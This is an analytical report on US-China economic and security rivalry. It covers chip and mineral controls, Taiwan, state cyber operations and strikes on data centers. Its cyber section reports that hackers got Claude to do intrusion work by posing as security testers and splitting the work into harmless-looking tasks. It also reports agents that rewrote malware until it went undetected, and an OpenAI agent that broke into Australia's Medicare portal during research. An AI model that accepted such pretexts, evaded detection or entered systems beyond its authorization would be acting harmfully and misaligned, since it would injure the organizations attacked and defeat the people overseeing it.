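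The Chinese account of the deal listed fewer Chinese concessions than the White House's did, as China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* pointed out. *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, found the two sides' statements broadly consistent, but there was no official joint text. China did begin issuing general licenses for rare earth exports. Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce* took this as a sign that the deal was working, although Beijing would not say how many exporters had one. The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force throughout.

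In the days before the truce was due to end on November 10, 2026, both governments extended it by two months. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China extended its pause on the October 2025 mineral controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended but continued to charge a 10 percent tariff. The two governments had proposed $60 billion in mutual tariff cuts after a September summit in Washington, but AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) described the plan as unfinished.

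Less than a week after the extension, the United States announced another control. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in third countries without bringing them into China. The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China. It also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

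The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's power. Nvidia's H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. By the estimate cited earlier, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of a million H200s. Data centers that already serve these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so the rule would take full effect about five weeks after the truce expires.

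BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the trade talks with China, so officials who wanted to protect the truce probably knew about the rule and judged that the truce would survive it.

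So far it has. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had expressed "strong dissatisfaction" two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but no resolution on AI chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". In 2025, China had taken countermeasures within ten days of a new American control. This time Beijing may have been waiting until January to respond.

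### The chips that Beijing did not want

The United States also loosened one control. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than anything the company had been allowed to sell in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order, and sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States. An American laboratory had to test each shipment.

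By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, attributed this to conditions on both sides. American law does not allow a fee on exports, so the chips had to pass through the United States for the government to collect its share, and officials in Beijing worried that someone might tamper with them on the way. Beijing had also advised Chinese companies to hold back from buying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that China wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Trump gave a similar explanation after visiting Beijing, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

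*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

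An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Beijing would have let them in if it cared only about catching up quickly. Its refusal fits the realist prediction that a state will give up a great deal to escape dependence on a rival. It also fits Copeland's theory of trade expectations, since a supplier that banned a product in 2022 and allowed it in 2026 could ban it again in 2027.

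Chinese chips have replaced American ones for some AI work in China. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips, but Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2026 that its share had effectively fallen to zero. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model for users is easier to move to new hardware than training one, and Huawei still produces far fewer chips than Nvidia. China can therefore replace American chips for some uses sooner than it can make as many chips as it needs.

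### The quarrel over distillation

Chip controls are less useful if a developer can get much of the benefit of a large American training run by training its own model on the American model's answers, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

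Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusation gives Washington grounds to cut off access to models, as it has with chips. Such a cutoff would be hard to enforce, since a developer can send its questions through many accounts in other countries. It would also be hard to confine to the accused companies, and legitimate Chinese users would learn, as chip buyers have, that they can lose access to American suppliers.

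### Taiwan: a shield, a prize or neither

Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. China regards the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. In a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield". In this view, a war would stop production that everyone needs, which gives China a reason not to start one and the United States a reason to help prevent it.

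The plants might instead invite an attack by a government that hoped to control the supply of AI chips, even though it could not run the plants for long without foreign suppliers. *Broken Nest* (2021), an article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan remove this temptation by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat is hard to believe because Taiwan would have to wreck its own economy just after losing a war. It would also fail against a Chinese government whose main aim was to deprive the United States of chips.

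Both arguments may exaggerate the importance of chips. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. China's largest military exercises around the island have followed political events. It held one in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, and another in May 2024 after the inauguration of Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist. China held no exercise on that scale in the weeks after the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. It did make a large naval deployment about a week after the December 2024 rule, but the likelier reason is that Lai had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Xinhua's account did not connect the remark with chips.

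Even if politics determines whether China wants to attack Taiwan, the economic cost can still affect its decision. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the first-year losses from a war over Taiwan and from a blockade without a war.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

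One estimate puts the world's loss in a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. The two figures measure different things, and both depend on guesses about how long the chips would be missing and who would impose sanctions. Both predate most of the boom in AI spending, so they probably understate U.S. losses.

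Bloomberg estimates that China would lose far more than the United States in a war over Taiwan. Export controls remove only part of that loss, because China also imports huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips and would lose much of its trade with rich countries. Buying H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, would have given China a larger stake in the survival of TSMC's plants there, as renting computers in Malaysia that run on Taiwanese chips did. Beijing has limited the H200 purchases and Washington is now limiting the rentals, which slightly weakens the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry.

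New plants abroad mainly affect American incentives. TSMC has pledged $165 billion for factories and other facilities in Arizona. Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will be less willing to defend them once it can make its own chips, and in 2025 their government rejected a proposal by Lutnick to split production for the American market equally between the two countries. But domestic factories would also relieve some of the pressure on an American president to give in to a blockade of Taiwan, because American data centers would depend less on chips shipped from the island. Neither effect will be large for several years, because Taiwan keeps TSMC's newest processes at home.

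### Whether coercion brought war closer

In four years of export controls, neither the United States nor China fired on the other over chips or minerals, and the two sharpest rounds, in the spring and autumn of 2025, both led to talks within weeks. By then, each side had shown that it could stop factories in the other country or its allies. This mutual vulnerability is the best explanation for the timing of the Busan truce, but Trump also liked announcing deals and wanted soybean sales and action on fentanyl.

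Critics of détente think the United States is giving up too much for this calm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in May that every Nvidia chip sold to China meant fewer for American companies and a smaller American lead. The truce also keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold, so Chinese companies on the Entity List can keep buying through subsidiaries. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year. Critics believe Beijing learned in 2025 that it could use rare earths to block American controls, and that it will do so again.

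The H200 episode weakens the complaint about chip sales, because Beijing refused most of the chips. The complaint that China can veto new U.S. controls is stronger, but if China had such a veto, Washington probably would not have issued the November 2026 rule three days before a summit.

Those who think controls provoke China point out that nearly every major American step was followed by a Chinese one, and that the later Chinese steps reached further. Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. BIS reached the same conclusion when it allowed the H200 sales, which its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But China had been subsidizing its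 chipmakers since at least 2014, so the controls sped up a policy that already existed. China has so far responded with trade countermeasures rather than force.

The record therefore better supports the claim that interdependence spreads harm than the claim that coercion leads to war. It covers only four years and one pair of rivals, and for most of that time each could badly hurt the other without fighting. Both are trying to end this vulnerability. American officials are paying for mines and magnet factories outside China, while Huawei is expanding its production. If both succeed, the mutual vulnerability behind the truce will end while the dispute over Taiwan remains.

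## The record of cyber operations against civilian systems

Governments hide their hacking, unlike their export controls, so most public knowledge of it comes from victims, security companies and accusing governments, who all choose what to reveal. None of the known cases started a war. They include a Russian attack that disabled companies around the world, years of Chinese intrusions into American utilities, and break-ins carried out mostly by AI.

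### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, computers across Ukraine stopped working. Russian military hackers had broken into the small company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes, and sent its customers malicious code through the program's updates. The code then spread by itself inside each customer's network, partly by using a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for spying and that thieves had published that spring. Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but the code included no working way to restore the files.

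A foreign company could lose computers on several continents because one office did business in Ukraine. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to close port terminals worldwide and spent up to $300 million, much of it on replacing tens of thousands of machines. The journalist Andy Greenberg wrote in *Wired* that Maersk rebuilt its network from the only surviving copy of a key directory, which was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware reached it. The drugmaker Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from an American government stockpile, and a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records.

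| Company | Business | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx | Parcels | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |

These five companies lost about $2.1 billion, and a former White House official later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That share probably refers to infected machines, because the largest known financial losses were elsewhere. The code also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests its makers did not expect it to spread so far.

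Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the 2017 cyberattack. Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reported that the White House promised "international consequences" but would not name them. The consequences were sanctions in March 2018 and criminal charges against six Russian officers in 2020. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that its policies excluded acts of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck.

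NotPetya is the clearest case of harm spreading through shared software to countries outside a dispute. It is also evidence that a nuclear power can do billions of dollars in damage to its rivals' companies without provoking an armed response. It is harder to say what would have happened if the same code had killed hundreds of people, or had arrived while Russian and American forces were already facing each other.

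### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In 2023 Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered networks in Guam, where the United States has bases it would need in a war over Taiwan. American agencies later confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organizations, according to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024). The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

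The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning, which means seeking hidden access to networks in peacetime so that it could disrupt them later. According to a fact sheet described by CISA (2024), the American agency for civilian cyber defense, the disruption would come in "a major crisis or conflict" with the United States. The group mostly used administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which left little for antivirus software to detect.

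The FBI removed Volt Typhoon's code from hundreds of hijacked routers around the start of 2024. By then the hackers were already using another network, which researchers exposed in October 2026. They had used it to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the network relayed their traffic through home and small-office routers in several countries, and that each chain of relays lasted only a few hours. Sources quoted in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected.

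Salt Typhoon, by contrast, is mainly known for spying. In late 2024 the White House said the group had entered at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected records of who had called whom, listened to some political figures and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In a joint advisory announced by CISA (2025), agencies described overlapping activity across several sectors and continents and said it fed a global espionage system.

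Beijing denies both campaigns, and in 2024 a Chinese government center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan and made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. If the Americans understood correctly, China may have wanted them to know about some of its access, since the access could deter the United States only if American officials knew about it.

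China also accuses the United States of pre-positioning. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that Chinese banks, phone networks and power grids use. The Foreign Ministry repeated the charge in August 2026, after the US Justice Department seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms. The department blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for operations against targets including NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, according to *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (The News International, 2026). *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said the American statement lacked evidence and complained that Washington had never answered the accusation about the time center. At the same briefing Lin called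 on both countries to lead in observing international rules in cyberspace, according to *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (Global Times, 2026).

China has published less technical evidence than Western agencies and companies, but its accusation is plausible. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. China and the United States can therefore each describe their own intrusions as a response to the other's.

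### Why spying and sabotage look alike

A spy and a saboteur who break into a power company's network both have to obtain passwords, learn how the network is laid out and avoid detection. Their actions may differ only at the end, when the spy copies data and the saboteur gives a destructive command. A defender who finds an intruder before then has to guess the intruder's purpose.

An intruder's choice of target can help show whether it plans to spy or to sabotage. A small water utility has few secrets worth stealing, and American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage. The target is much weaker evidence when it is a telephone company, which is valuable to both spies and saboteurs. An intruder's purpose may also change. Salt Typhoon could have used its access to shut down a phone network if Beijing had decided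 to do so and had learned enough about the equipment.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that states break into foreign networks partly to learn what attacks the other side is preparing. The victim can't tell that such an intrusion is defensive, so it may take fright and break into the intruder's networks in return.

Hidden access can also disappear, which gives its owner a reason to use it early. Suppose a government has access to 20 utilities, and each has a 2 percent chance of discovering the intrusion in a given week. After three weeks, the government should still have access to about 19. If a crisis prompts a harder search that raises the weekly chance to 30 percent, the government should have access to only about seven after three weeks. A sensible search for intruders could therefore lead the intruder to attack before it loses access.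 The incentive is weaker if the intruder has other options or expects to get back in easily, as Volt Typhoon's return suggests it might.

### Break-ins run by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

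Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. At ten minutes per target every four hours, one person could supervise about two dozen intrusions at once. But only a handful of the actual intrusions succeeded, and the hackers had to check Claude's output because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

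Other groups soon adopted the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-linked operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another case, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. According to CyberScoop, the report also covers a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed attack tools.

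Investigators used to treat an attack's skill as a sign that a government was behind it, since few others had the people to carry one out. Anthropic's investigators say that skill no longer indicates this. A state can therefore hide more easily among criminals, and a government under pressure can more easily mistake a criminal attack for one by another state.

Artex is a tool that directs AI models through the steps of a break-in. A Chinese engineer published it in the summer of 2026 for use in cyber defense, and both criminals and states adopted it. The FBI warned that some intruders had used it to gain privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The engineer withdrew the code on October 8, but copies remained. A count through late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90 percent of which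 first appeared after the withdrawal (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI*). Some of the panels belong to researchers.

In November, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system for analyzing public information, and officials could not yet say who. By December 4, American officials thought that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex against the CIA system, and probably also against an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. Constantin (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that it was still unclear how serious the breaches were. Artex's Chinese origin proves little about who used it, because anyone could download the tool. An executive at an offensive cyber company told reporters that Artex gives up stealth and depth for speed. A state preparing for sabotage years ahead would therefore probably still prefer Volt Typhoon's slower methods.

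### Flaws that AI finds

AI models also find flaws in software that both sides use. A defender can repair such a flaw and an attacker can exploit it, so the advantage goes to whoever acts first on the most machines. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, which many of the world's websites use, and in Java, which many large companies rely on. Each discovery began a rush to install updates. Google reported that hackers use AI to work out which flaws those updates repair, which endangers everyone who has not yet installed them.

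For now, AI may help attackers more than defenders. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* reporter, wrote that people were discovering flaws at three times the previous year's pace and that hackers now exploited the average flaw a week before its disclosure (McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). The balance could shift toward defenders over several years, because repaired flaws stay repaired and the number of old ones is finite. Utilities will be among the last to benefit, since many run equipment that they can't easily update or switch off.

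AI companies are targets too. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing security reviews, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remained vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had conducted the reviews without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). An intruder in an AI laboratory might want to copy a model or to corrupt it, so the laboratory, like a power company, would have to guess the intruder's purpose.

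### A breach that no government ordered

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while doing health research. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and described it in a speech at the United Nations, and that his government was examining whether three other systems had also been compromised.

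Australia is an American ally and had no reason to suspect Washington of ordering the intrusion. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese health ministry's network during a blockade of Taiwan, Chinese investigators could have correctly traced the intrusion to an American company's servers and still misjudged why it happened. They would have seen an American AI system taking private records from a civilian network, and OpenAI's explanation would have sounded to them like a cover story.

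Three months is also longer than most crises last. An explanation would be useful only if it arrived within hours, but the company would first have to notice the breach, and the American government might know no more about it than the Chinese government. Even if it noticed in time, the company might have to show a foreign government its internal logs to prove that nobody gave the order, and those logs could reveal how the model works.

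### A week of outages

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, at least seven large American organizations had serious technical failures. Microsoft's email and office services failed first. On November 13 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on November 16, as did Apple, Marriott and a classified NSA network the next day.

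Officials said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them, though many people suspected an attack. The organizations gave more ordinary causes, such as a software bug at JPMorgan and a faulty network fix at Microsoft. The flights stopped because work to replace old copper wiring at a facility in Arkansas had flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's problem came from installing updates after the PHP discovery. AI had therefore contributed to at least one outage, by prompting defensive updates.

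Clusters like this can occur by chance. If large organizations together average two such failures a week and the failures are independent, about one year in five should include a calendar week with seven or more. A shared cause, such as hurried updates, makes clusters more common.

In a crisis with China, officials would have had to weigh these outages alongside what they already knew about Volt Typhoon. Grounded flights, frozen payments and an NSA network outage are close to what a planner might want in the first days of a war. The FAA found the cause of its outage within about a day, but a president who expected missiles might not feel able to wait that long. Many people would not believe an official denial, which would add to the pressure. A government used to outages from bad updates could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the start of a real attack as another accident.

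### How often hacking leads to armed retaliation

Governments have rarely answered hacking with force. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 had engaged in cyber conflict. Those 20 pairs had about 110 incidents, which formed 45 disputes. Most did little damage, and the two concluded that the rivals were showing restraint. In a later book with Benjamin Jensen, they counted 192 operations from 2000 to 2014 and judged that 11 had won a concession.

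Hacking has had little visible effect on fighting. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 acts of violence in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found no sign that the cyberattacks changed what happened on the battlefield.

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, argues that governments find hacking a poor way to escalate and sometimes a useful way to avoid escalating. A serious operation takes a long time to prepare, because the attacker needs access to the right network at the right moment, and its effects are often limited and temporary. It may also reveal access that intelligence agencies would rather keep, and its secrecy lets a victim ignore it without losing face. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian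 computer systems instead.

Victims have usually responded with cyber operations of their own, sanctions or diplomacy. When Iranian hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania broke off relations with Iran, but its prime minister decided not to ask NATO to invoke its mutual defense clause. The best-known military responses targeted armed groups in wars already under way. An American air strike killed an Islamic State hacker in Syria in 2015, and Israel bombed a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said housed Hamas's hackers.

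The numbers are less conclusive than they look. If none of 45 disputes led to armed retaliation, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Researchers also count only disclosed operations, and states may have avoided the most destructive ones for fear of retaliation. In that case, the data show that mild hacking rarely provokes armed retaliation, but they provide little evidence about an attack that left a large city without water. The war games and surveys described earlier support the Lonergans' view that people treat hacking as less serious than bombing, but they also provide little evidence about extreme cases.

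### Taiwan and AI agents

Once a war over Taiwan had begun, the question would be whether hacking would widen it. China could use its access to delay American forces by disrupting the ports, railways and power supplies that they share with civilians. Russia tried something similar on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022 by disabling modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Russia later relied mainly on missiles and drones to damage Ukraine's power grid, which suggests that armies have less need to hack targets they can bomb.

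China has far fewer non-nuclear weapons that can reach the American mainland than Russia had that could reach Ukraine, so hacking would be more valuable to China than it was to Russia. Chinese planners might regard a regional blackout as milder than a missile strike on a base. American leaders might disagree, especially if patients died. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", including one on civilian infrastructure. Such a response to hacking is very unlikely, but the policy did not rule it out. The peacetime record therefore offers only limited reassurance about a conflict over Taiwan, where the stakes that restrained attackers and victims would be different.

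AI agents weaken some of the Lonergans' reasons for restraint more than others. Preparing an operation may take hours instead of months, and a government that can find new flaws quickly has less reason to save its access for spying. Lasting physical damage remains difficult because it often requires detailed knowledge of particular machines. The AI-run campaigns described above mostly stole information.

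More operations could also raise the total risk, even if each one carries little risk. Suppose each intrusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a crisis. The risk of a crisis is then about 1 percent in a year with 100 intrusions and 63 percent in a year with 10,000. The chance per intrusion would probably fall as victims got used to intrusions. In the autumn of 2026, American officials responded to a great deal of AI-assisted hacking with warnings and advice on defense.

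Human approval has so far slowed these campaigns at their most dangerous steps. In the 2025 operation, a person had to approve Claude's move from scouting to breaking in. A government that expected to lose its access within hours might drop that requirement, and an agent with wrong information could then mistake a hospital for a military supplier and disable it.

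## The record of physical attacks on data centers

A drone attack on a data center may damage the machines, while a hacker who shuts the center down usually leaves them working. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centers from the air, and customers permanently lost some of the data inside. The Intercept (2026) called Iran's the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

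### The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of missiles and drones at neighboring states. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site and missed.

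AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that a fire in one zone does not stop the others. Its UAE region has three zones, and the drones disabled two of them. Many cloud databases keep a copy of each record in every zone and accept a change only if most of the copies agree, so they keep working after losing one zone but stop after losing two. If accidents shut down each zone independently on one day in a thousand, two would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. Engineers therefore had good reason to plan for losing only one.

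Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and Careem, a ride and delivery app, had outages. AWS urged customers to copy their data to other regions. The UAE sites were still not working normally on March 11. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to what customers had stored at two of the three damaged sites, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

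Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Setting fire to a building seems unlikely to reveal that. In a RUSI commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia say they think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, warn companies that serve the American military, and make ordinary people feel the war. Each of these motives would make sense even if no military had used the data centers.

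On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. On March 31 Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. An analysis from Georgia Tech cites a report of another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1 and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

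### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026. About three weeks later, Ukraine started hitting Russian ones, including three that belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxi, food delivery and cloud services.

| Date | Attacker | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services ran from backup sites |
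| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels off the air |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; operations suspended |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled, by the drone maker's account |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Shutdown |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | No disruption, by the bank's account |
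| October 18 | Ukraine | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Owner gave few details |

The Russian strikes also left some people in Kyiv without internet, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Both Kyiv sites in the table were in office buildings, so the attacks endangered people as well as data. Ukraine had limited the damage by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries.

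Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which left Yandex with less protection. Yandex had practiced for an accident at one of its six data centers, but lost three in four days. Taxi, delivery, banking and map services failed in many places, as did Yandex's voice assistant. Commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point as saying that the Kaluga site was Yandex's largest and was designed to draw 63 megawatts.

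In November, Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84 percent was lost because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex then changed its default backup settings. On December 2, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its file storage service. Most of the lost access was therefore temporary, and extra copies could have prevented much of the permanent loss. But copies don't replace lost computing power, which is the larger problem for AI.

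### The damage to Russian AI

Yandex's three damaged data centers housed all three of its working supercomputers. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the other leading Russian AI developer, planned to open the country's biggest supercomputer at Balakovo in 2027. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report from October, said neither company would disclose whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers. A month later, *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Yandex's supercomputers had been hit. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

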